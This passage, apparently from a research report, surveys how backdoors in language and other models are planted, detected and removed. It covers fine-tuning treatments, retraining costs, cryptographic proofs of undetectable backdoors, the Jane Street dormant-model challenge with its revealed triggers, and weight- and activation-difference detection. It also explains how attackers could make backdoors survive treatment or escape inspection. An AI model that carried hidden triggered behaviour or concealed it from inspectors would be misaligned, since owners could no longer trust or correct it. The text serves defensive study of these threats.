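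Lin and colleagues found a similar limit themselves. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word or phrase, Locphylax left the backdoor working 23% of the time in Llama 3.

Both methods did little damage to performance on the task used in training. With Locphylax, average accuracy on film reviews rose slightly in all three models. BackFlush kept accuracy within about two points of where it started, but the models became worse at predicting simple children's stories, with perplexity rising by 11% to 25%. Neither group gives a running time. Both methods use two rounds of fine-tuning, so they probably take far less computation than training a model, but how much less depends on the amount of data.

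Rachapudi and colleagues are also unclear about the size of the models they used. They describe the Llama and Qwen models as having 1 billion weights in the text, but list 8 billion and 7 billion in their results table.

Rachapudi and colleagues designed BackFlush to preserve watermarks, hidden signatures that let a developer prove ownership of a model, and it did so while removing backdoors. This result is also puzzling, because they say a watermark works in the same way as a backdoor, with a secret trigger and a prepared response. If the two are so alike, an attacker might be able to build a backdoor that survives BackFlush as a watermark does, and the experiments don't rule this out.

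### Backdoors the researchers planted themselves

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers nearly always remove backdoors they planted themselves, of kinds they already know, in small models. They also tend to use the same few attacks, so a new method may work well against those attacks but few others.

How a backdoor was inserted also matters. Iwahana and colleagues inserted theirs by fine-tuning, as did Rachapudi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors inserted through reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights. None of the three groups tested removal on a model that had picked up its backdoor from poisoned web text during pretraining. Such a backdoor has already survived much further training, so it may be harder to remove.

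A larger set of tests also supports the basic method, though the results are less clear-cut. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which the defender planted a harmless backdoor in an agent and then removed it. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it then eliminated almost all the rest.

The results were worse when an agent had several backdoors. With up to four present, further fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the triggers and removed that backdoor, 52 of the 60 others disappeared with it. But an owner could not know whether their model contained one of the eight that remained.

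NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), identifies a direction in the model's activations associated with the backdoor and edits the weights so that they no longer produce activity in that direction. After treatment, the activations for prompts with and without the trigger were indistinguishable, while harmful requests still produced the activity associated with refusing. The tests included triggers modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*, but each of the two models tested had only 4 billion weights.

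None of these experiments shows what would happen if an attacker designed a backdoor to resist the treatment. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor can suppress others, but it acknowledges that an attacker could counter this by training a backdoor to change the model's activations differently from the backdoors that defenders normally plant. Iwahana and colleagues mention the same possibility and leave it for future work.

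An attacker could keep adjusting a backdoor until it survived the eight-minute treatment, just as they could to evade a published scanner. A hundred attempts would cost about $42 in computing time for the treatment alone. Theorists have proved that backdoors can be removed from some simple kinds of model without being detected, but the treatments described here have no such guarantee.

### How much ability does removal cost?

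Some treatments damage the model badly. Das and colleagues planted backdoors that made a model hostile towards a chosen subject, then tested a method called CROW. It fine-tunes the suspect model so that activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause sudden jumps. The treated model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 0.46 to between 0.3 and 0.4 in most cases. In the worst case it fell to 0.11, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

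CROW didn't always remove the bias either. Against the most effective attack, the average hostility score was about 0.4 both before and after treatment, compared with 0.13 for the clean model.

Das and colleagues had more success with CleanGen, which leaves the backdoor in place and blocks its effects. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces that token with one from the clean model. This brought hostility back to roughly its normal level, with almost no loss on MMLU.

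But CleanGen needs both models in memory, which doubles the computing overhead for as long as the owner uses the suspect model. In this test, the clean companion was the original, unpoisoned model. An owner who had that model could use it instead, unless the suspect model had an extra ability worth keeping.

A treated model may lose ability because of the further training, which can damage a clean model too, rather than because the backdoor was removed. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this effect in models that classify small images. For each poisoned model, they trained a second model with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. They then applied the same treatment to both.

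Across seven treatments for one common attack, the poisoned models lost an average of 2.34 percentage points of accuracy. Their twins, which had no backdoor to remove, lost 1.98 points, about 85% as much.

The remaining 0.36 points aren't a reliable measure of the accuracy lost through removal. The margin of error includes zero, and the twins were already about two points more accurate than the poisoned models before treatment. After treatment they were still 2.42 points ahead. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell from the data how much of that gap comes from removing the backdoor, and they don't offer a corrected figure.

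The losses also varied widely between treatments. The twins lost only 0.13 points after ordinary fine-tuning but 5.7 after a method called I-BAU, and they lost 33 after an eighth treatment, which the averages exclude. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. After one pruning method, a clean model lost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

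A treatment can even seem to improve a model. Xu and colleagues found that three attacks in a widely used set of test models came with a faulty training schedule. The learning rate didn't fall towards the end of training as it should have, which left the models less accurate. Fine-tuning them to remove the backdoor also completed part of their training, so accuracy rose. In one case, three fine-tuning treatments raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the schedule, the same treatments lowered it by 0.78 points.

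This casts doubt on claims that backdoors can be removed from language models without harming performance. Llama's usefulness rose after the dummy-backdoor treatment, and accuracy rose slightly after Locphylax, but both groups compared each poisoned model only with itself before treatment. Extra training might have improved a clean model more. The results in *TARE* come from image classifiers, so they can't settle the question for language models. However, Xu and colleagues point out that *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* also attributes a language model's loss of ability to the additional training itself.

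The loss in clean models matters most when someone wants to treat models without searching them. If *p* is the chance that a model has a backdoor, the average loss is:

**average loss = (1 − *p*) × loss in a clean model + *p* × loss in a backdoored model**

In the library where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the image results imply that treating every model would cause an average loss of 1.98 points, almost all of it in clean models. Scanning first and treating only the 109 flagged models would reduce the average to about 0.02 points. A search can therefore be worthwhile even if removal doesn't require one, because most of the clean models can then be left untreated.

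### Starting again from clean data

The last resort is to discard the model and train a new one on clean data. Researchers who study how to make models forget information judge other methods against this, because a model never trained on the poisoned data can't have learned a backdoor from it.

Retraining costs far more than the treatments. Hu and colleagues' run used 1,728 chip-hours for a model with 4 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so the table gives rough estimates by scaling up from that run at the same $3 per chip-hour.

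| Weights | Training text | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 1,728 | $5,200 |
| 8 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 346,000 | $1 million |
| 400 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 17.3 million | $52 million |

These estimates leave out the cost of staff, failed runs, fine-tuning and checking the data. Retraining the model with 8 billion weights would still cost more than two million times as much as the 42-cent treatment.

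How much more retraining costs than the attack depends on how much poison the attacker needs. Writing 500,000 poisoned documents to make an agent run a command would cost about $1,500 at the price assumed earlier. If that many documents were still enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, retraining would cost nearly 700 times as much as writing them. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1% of the text, the documents would cost $150,000, and retraining would cost about seven times as much. Both estimates leave out the cost of getting the documents into the training data.

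An owner who knows where the poison came from may not have to retrain the model from scratch. If it was in the fine-tuning data, they can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If it was in the pretraining data, they can restart from a copy saved before the model reached the poisoned text, provided they kept one.

If the developer doesn't know the trigger, retraining may insert the backdoor again. The developer has to decide which text to leave out, and a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens can look ordinary.

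Discarding training text at random doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker had placed 250 documents, the developer would have to discard 60% of its training text to bring the expected number down to 100, which was too few to create a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. If the attacker had placed 2,500, the developer would have to discard 96%.

Dropping a suspect source, such as every page with public comments, is more practical, but it works only if the poisoned data came from that source. Otherwise, the developer could spend $1 million on a new model with the same backdoor and would still have no trigger to test it with.

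## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who has all the weights?

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can backdoor certain simple or specially designed networks so that even someone with all the weights couldn't tell them from clean ones in any practical amount of time. These networks are very different from today's language models. A proof from October 2026 also shows that attackers who only poison training data can't make a backdoor undetectable in this way.

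Mud can hide part of the seabed from a minehunter, while a model's owner can read every weight exactly. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the owner can know every weight without understanding what the model does with them.

### Reading a model without understanding it

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, found by Thomas Read, that uses a logical formula instead of a network. The formula's inputs can be pictured as a row of 50 switches. The clean formula answers yes when switches 49 and 50 are both on. The backdoored formula also answers yes when the first 49 switches are on and the last is off. The two formulas disagree on only that one of the 2⁵⁰ possible settings (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵), so testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

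Read's formula has no part that hardly ever does anything, so an inspector who can read it won't find a backdoor by looking for a part that stays idle until a rare trigger appears. When the switches are set at random, every AND and OR in the formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight.

Rewriting the formula makes the backdoor obvious. It becomes "switches 49 and 50 are on, or switches 1 to 49 are all on", and the second condition is true for only one setting in 2⁴⁹. Both versions give identical answers, and the inspector had all the information from the start. Researchers are still looking for ways to do something similar with trained networks.

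### What "undetectable" means

Better tools might solve that problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical tool would find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model reverses its decision. The company could then sell rejected applicants a service that adjusts the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

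This backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase. The company uses the key to work out a small change for whatever application it is given.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The measure of success is the test's advantage:

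**advantage = |chance of an alarm on a backdoored model − chance of an alarm on a clean model|**

These two chances are the detection rate and the false positive rate. For an undetectable backdoor, the advantage of every efficient test must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length. The detection rate is then almost equal to the false positive rate, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a clean result.

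The definition of an undetectable backdoor has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also has a complete description of the model, including every weight. A backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense may be easy to spot in the weights.

### Hiding a signature check

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a code attached to a message to prove who sent it. The sender produces it with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but that key doesn't help them forge a signature.

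The attacker adds such a check to the model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer instead of its own. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model otherwise behaves as before.

This works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "reject". The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

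The proof covers only black-box testing, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check in the weights. An inspector might recognise the check and remove it. But even after finding the check and its public key, the inspector couldn't produce an input that set it off, and so, in the terms used for mines, could locate the backdoor but not sweep it.

Seeing the attacker use the backdoor would help a defender only a little, because examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone produce new ones. A defender who blocked every trigger seen so far would still be exposed to the next one.

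Further training might not remove the check either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The fine-tuning treatments described earlier would have no effect, though an owner who tried to fine-tune the model would soon notice this.

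### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even to someone with all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer between input and output. The trainer sets the first layer's weights at random, applies a cosine function to that layer's outputs, and trains only the final layer.

The attacker follows this method exactly, with the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the client receives the training data and the random numbers as well as the weights.

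The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical problem is to find an unusually short step from one point to another. Many of the codes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of these problems.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and a different function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It relies on a different assumption, that the planted clique problem is hard to solve. The problem is to find a group of points that someone has secretly joined to one another within a large set of points joined at random.

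These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature check doesn't. The attacker triggers them by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. Developers normally train all the layers of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. They call the construction a proof of concept.

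Later researchers found a more basic problem with the lattice version, which is that its key gives the attacker no special power. Many clean models can already be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones the key provides.

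### When more computing power doesn't help

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that avoids this problem and works in networks with many layers. The 2022 white-box constructions rely on the tester having limited computing power, but this one is statistically undetectable. This means that backdoored models, as a group, are so similar to clean ones that even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing.

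The limit depends on the first layer, which reduces *n* input values to a smaller set of *m* values. The greatest possible advantage is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, if the first layer reduces a million values to a thousand, the advantage is at most about 0.03. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models could then catch at most about 13% of backdoored ones.

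The backdoor lets the attacker take any input and find a clearly different one that the model treats as almost identical, which is the opposite of an adversarial example. This could, for instance, produce a false match in a system that compares images. Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on small pictures of clothes. The network treated a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it as much more alike than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

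To see why such pairs exist, suppose the first layer computes 3*a* − 2*b* from two numbers, *a* and *b*. Adding 2 to *a* and 3 to *b* leaves the result unchanged, so the later layers receive the same value for the original and changed inputs. Such a change is easy to find with two numbers, but with thousands of numbers and only small whole-number changes allowed, finding one is believed to be as hard as solving lattice problems. The attacker knows one because they chose it before generating the layer.

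Clean networks of this kind also contain such changes, but nobody knows what they are. Unlimited computing power is therefore of little use in telling a clean network from a backdoored one, and the hiding doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that other people can't find equally good pairs for themselves.

The proof applies to networks that meet three conditions:

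- The first layer consists of random weights drawn from a bell curve, reduces the number of values, and stays fixed during training.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes can't almost disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition has precedents in machine learning. They suspect that other kinds of random first layer would work too, but haven't proved it.

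### Checking one input at a time

If nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, its owner might still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. One of those inputs is drawn at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean function on all but a small share of inputs, ε.
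4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Drawing the trigger at random favours the defender. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues say that allowing this would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of losing rises roughly in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, until it reaches the 50% expected from guessing. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the product is 0.0001 and the defender nearly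 always wins. If it affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because a function of limited flexibility has to take a strange form to change its answer on so few inputs. The defender can learn a more normal function from samples of the suspect one, repeat this several times, and take a vote among the learned functions' answers to an input. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

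The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast version exists whenever the functions can be learned quickly from examples. For some functions, a defender can do even better by looking at how the model reaches its answer.

Decision trees are the clearest case of a model in which a defender can detect a backdoor. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach an answer. If the inputs are random, an answer that comes after 20 questions applies to one input in 2²⁰, or about a million. A tree with 1,000 possible answers therefore needs 20 or more questions for at most 0.1% of inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to come after many questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes too many. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

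No fast defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker could use it to hide how a program treats the trigger differently from other inputs, even from a defender who has both the program and the trigger.

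This proof rules out a universal defence, but a particular model may still be easy to defend. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling used in the proof. They find it much more plausible that trained models are obfuscated in the looser sense that their workings are hard to follow.

### Correcting a model without searching it

Some of the same cryptographers have also proved that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

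The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) explains it with a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose you need 595 + 1,431 but worry that the calculator gets this particular sum wrong. You pick a random number, such as 208, add it to the first number and subtract it from the second. The calculator then adds 803 and 1,223, which have the same sum as the original numbers, 2,026. You repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

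Suppose the calculator gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. Each attempt uses three calculations, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The majority answer from 101 attempts would be right about 99% of the time, even if you never find out which calculations were wrong.

The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a straight line. Suppose the correct answer for any input *x* between 0 and 100 is 3*x* + 2. The owner knows that the answers lie on a line but doesn't know which one. An attacker has supplied a model that is right for most inputs but gives 500 instead of 122 when *x* is 40.

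To find the value at 40 without relying on the model's answer there, the owner queries the model at two random points, such as 10 and 70, and gets 32 and 212. The line through those answers rises by 180 over a distance of 60, or 3 per unit, so its value at 40 is 32 + 3 × 30 = 122.

One of the random points might also be corrupted, so the owner repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. If 5% of inputs are corrupted, both points in a pair are uncorrupted about 90% of the time. With 11 pairs, the chance that most contain a corrupted point is about 1 in 4,000.

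This works because the attacker can't corrupt most of the inputs without making the model inaccurate, and the owner can check its accuracy beforehand. The random points have to come from the whole range of inputs. In randomised smoothing, a related method, the owner averages the model's answers only to inputs close to the one in question, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting that entire neighbourhood.

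Real models take many input variables, so Goldwasser and colleagues draw a random line through the input in question and query the model at two points along it, chosen so that each one, taken alone, is as random as any ordinary input. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, but the errors do. With *n* variables, the basic method requires the model to be accurate on most inputs to within 1/(20*n*) of the error the owner will accept. If a house-price model has 100 variables and the owner will accept an error of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents on most houses.

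The correction also leaves the backdoor in the model, and the owner has to repeat the correction for every answer, which takes 22 queries in the example with 11 pairs. Another method from Goldwasser and colleagues produces a whole clean model, but it works only for certain functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

### What structure the true answers need

All these methods work on an untrusted model, provided the owner knows what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a combination of a few strong yes-or-no patterns. The inputs also have to be spread evenly over a known range.

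If the correct answers had no pattern, like a list of coin tosses, knowing the answer for one input wouldn't help predict the answer for any other. Correcting the model would then take about as much data as training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for methods that see only the model's inputs and outputs. They leave open whether someone with the weights could correct the model with less data.

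Nobody has found a suitable pattern for language. The right summary of a contract can't be calculated from the summaries of two random contracts, and a request usually has many acceptable answers.

### How far the proofs reach

The table shows what each proof about hiding a backdoor covers.

| Result | Models covered | Who can't detect it | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Someone who can only run the model | One-way functions exist |
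| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer of random weights with a cosine function | Someone with the weights and limited computing power | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network (2022) | One hidden layer of random weights with ReLU | Someone with the weights and limited computing power | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Statistical hiding (2026) | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Almost anyone, even with unlimited computing power | None for the hiding; lattice problems for the attacker's special power |
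| Obfuscated programs (2024) | Some programs, but not every model | Someone with the program, the trigger and limited computing power | One-way functions exist and obfuscation is possible |

Most of the guarantees would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the problem each relies on. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still regarded the lattice assumptions as standard. They noted that experts had studied these assumptions extensively while choosing codes to withstand quantum computers, and that breaking them would have sweeping consequences for computing. The results don't all depend on the same assumption, so a breakthrough on one problem wouldn't necessarily affect them all.

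The white-box proofs don't cover language models. The 2022 constructions have only one layer of random weights, whereas language models have many trained layers. A language model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, normally changes during training, so it doesn't meet the first condition of the 2026 result. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other work that extends undetectable backdoors to a class of language models, but it relies on obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient to use. Even the clean models would have to contain scrambled programs.

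The signature check comes closest to being usable. Goldwasser and colleagues think it could be a practical attack, and a language model can in principle contain such a check. But their proof doesn't show that the check would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights.

An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who gives the model examples with and without the trigger, each paired with the response the attacker wants. The model has to learn the rule that separates the two groups. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to teach.

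Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This helps defenders only if they already have examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an attack, but an owner who has never seen the backdoor work has no such examples. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, and doesn't show that detecting or removing the backdoor is easy.

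The cryptographic constructions require an attacker who can edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Provably hidden backdoors are therefore mainly a concern for people who get a finished model from a supplier they don't trust. A developer who controls the training but collects text from the web may still fail to find a backdoor, but none of these proofs shows that the search is hopeless.

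## What changes when the thing to be cleared can be copied and tested?

A model is cheaper and safer to clear than a minefield because it can be copied and tested, especially if its owner has the weights and a clean earlier version. But copying alone doesn't change the ratio between the cost of clearing a backdoor and the cost of inserting it. If a backdoor costs $100 to insert and $50,000 to clear, and the model has 10,000 copies, the costs per copy are $0.01 and $5, so clearing still costs 500 times as much.

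Other differences from mines favour the attacker. A backdoor has no fixed place or standard shape, it may depend on weights that the model also needs for ordinary tasks, and it can pass into models that people build from the original.

### Tests that hurt nobody

Eleven people died sweeping the North Sea barrage, but a tester who sets off a backdoor on an isolated computer only gets some bad text. The tester can set it off thousands of times and needs no specially built ship, so safety adds very little to the cost of clearing a model.

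A tester can also repeat a test on a model from the same starting point. Sweeping can run down the mines' ship counters, which changes the minefield for the next pass. A model's weights stay the same during testing, so a tester can change one word in a prompt, run it again and see what difference the word made.

Copying a model lets many tests run at once. A million tests of one second each would take a single chip about 278 hours and cost about $830 at $3 per hour. A thousand chips would finish in about 17 minutes for the same cost. Running tests in parallel reduces the time ratio but barely changes the cost ratio.

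Saved versions make mistakes less expensive. If a treatment ruins the model, the owner can reload the old weights and try another.

Cheaper computing helps the defender only if computing is a larger share of the defender's costs than of the attacker's. Suppose inserting a backdoor costs $100, including $30 for computing, and clearing it costs $50,000, including $40,000 for computing. If computing became ten times cheaper, insertion would cost $73 and clearing $14,000, so the ratio of clearing cost to insertion cost would fall from 500 to about 190. If the attacker spent mostly on computing and the defender mostly on wages, the ratio would rise instead.

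### No fixed place or shape

A minehunter looks for a solid object on the seabed or in the water above it. Someone searching a model for a backdoor has far fewer clues, as entrants discovered in a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. Jane Street planted backdoors in a warm-up model with 7 billion weights and three large models with 671 billion each, then invited the public to find them. Entrants could download all the weights.

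*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. Three entrants fully solved one of the large models. Its trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os showing the starting position for the Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules. The grid made the model work out the next position. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

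To insert the backdoors, Jane Street had changed only the layers that process each token separately in the case of the warm-up model, and only parts of the attention mechanism in the case of the large models. An entrant who had learned where to look in the warm-up therefore had to start the search again.

The warm-up trigger wasn't precise either. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that Jane Street found it often fired on general mentions of pi. This made the backdoor easier to find by accident but the exact trigger harder to identify. Another entrant writes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that so many prompts produced the golden ratio that it was hard to tell which one Jane Street had intended.

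Tests that were harmless and easy to run also produced many false alarms. Kruger spent six weeks on the contest, recorded more than 5,000 test results and announced triggers for all three large models, but all three were wrong. With these supposed triggers, the models complied when asked to write "I hate you" 100 times, which they normally refused to do. Kruger later concluded that the models had only been following the roles in the prompts.

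tushard was more careful and still found a convincing false lead. Asked to write code for checking a login, one model normally protected the passwords. When the instructions before the request began "Current year: 2025.", it compared the passwords as plain text. The effect was repeatable, but "Hello." had it too, while the year 2026 and the word "bananas" did not. None of this had anything to do with the Game of Life.

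Some behaviours that resemble backdoors are ordinary. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt that starts "Respond Spanish:". The phrase reliably switches the model to Spanish, much as three Latin words switched Godey and colleagues' models to German, but it is a normal instruction. A minehunter can discard a barrel once a diver has looked at it, whereas a tester who finds an odd response may be unable to tell from the response alone whether anyone planted it.

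A backdoor may also be hard to separate from the rest of the model, whereas a mine can be removed without altering the sea around it. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three general tests hardly moved, but scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. The poisoned training had changed more than the response to the trigger.

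Knowing what harm the backdoor caused didn't reveal where it was. Hughes and colleagues examined the direction in the models' activations associated with refusing harmful requests. One of their backdoors was meant to switch this direction off, but in four of the six models they tried, its strength was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one.

### Comparing a model with a clean version

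The defender's best way to find a backdoor with no fixed place is to compare the model with a reference model that lacks it. Anything the two models share can't explain why only one has the backdoor, so the search narrows to what differs. Kruger compared one of Jane Street's large models with its public original and found changes in 485 of 90,427 blocks of weights, or about 0.5%.

This amounts to a much smaller area *A* in the minefield formula. It doesn't guarantee success, since the model Kruger measured is one of the two that nobody solved.

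One way to use the difference is to exaggerate it. With *W* as the weights of the suspect model and *W*_ref as those of the reference, the tester builds a third model:

**amplified weights = *W*_ref + *α*(*W* − *W*_ref)**

Setting *α* to 0 gives the reference, and setting it to 1 gives the suspect. Values above 1 strengthen the effects of the later training, so the model may produce the attacker's output without the trigger. When entrants set *α* to around 5, the warm-up model recited the golden ratio repeatedly, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish.

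Knowing the backdoor's output made its trigger much easier to find in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. zxsimon worked backwards from the output, the golden ratio, using trigger inversion, which involved swapping tokens in a prompt one at a time. The search started from random tokens and arrived at prompts containing "pi" and "digit".

Amplification worked less well on the large models. Kruger never tried it, but believed afterwards that it would have exposed the Game of Life. zxsimon tried it on all three and got mainly encyclopedia-like text in various languages. After narrowing the amplification to certain parts, zxsimon wrongly settled on endless repetition of "ODE" as the likely output of the Game of Life model.

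*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant solved that model by a simpler method. After about a month of trying prompts and studying activations, the entrant abandoned those approaches on the last day and subtracted the weights of the public original from those of the backdoored model. In three early layers, the difference acted most strongly on tokens such as "O" and ".O". Given a list of these tokens, Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life. The backdoored model advanced a small grid to its next position, while another of Jane Street's models only described the pattern.

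Kruger had seen the same tokens but dismissed them as noise, preferring the English word "October". With a reference model, investigators know where to look, but they still have to recognise what they find.

A tester can also compare activations instead of weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 fine-tuned models of 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The planted behaviours included false facts about baking and a habit of giving risky financial advice. The procedure had three steps:

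1. They ran the fine-tuned model and its reference on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. They subtracted the reference's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of each text, then averaged the results for each position.
3. They translated the average difference into words. They also added it back to the model's activations at greater strength while the model answered unrelated questions.

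For the model trained on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference back and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling your risk to increase your returns.

An AI agent that received these clues and could ask both models five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The agent with the clues described 30% of the models almost completely, compared with 1% for the other agent.

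The reference can be an older version than the immediate parent. For ten of the models, Minder and colleagues used the pretrained version, from before chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the two models then included all of the chat training. An owner who has lost the last clean version may therefore be able to use an older one.

None of these models needed a secret trigger, however, and the clues were easy to hide. The clues arose because training on a single subject gave the models a constant leaning towards it. When the researchers added one unrelated web document for every ten about the false facts, the clues became much weaker. With equal numbers, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Web text costs almost nothing, but in some models adding it also made the false facts less effective.

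An attacker who poisons a normal fine-tuning dataset would get this disguise without extra effort, because most of the examples would be ordinary. Minder and colleagues found that general chat training leaves little or no readable trace. A backdoor whose examples make up 1% of such training may leave a trace that is far harder to read than the one left by training only on cake recipes.

Researchers have begun testing against that kind of evasion. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts the output of several comparison methods into a common form, a ranked list of tokens for each layer. It tests the methods on backdoors that make the model give a fixed reply, slip a topic into normal answers or obey harmful requests. Some of these backdoors are designed to defeat particular methods.

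Some comparisons between a clean model and a backdoored one require the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs both models on the same triggered prompts and measures which internal features differ. Because the prompts are identical, the differences come from the weights. Like an activation probe, this method can't find a backdoor until someone supplies the trigger.

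### When no clean version exists

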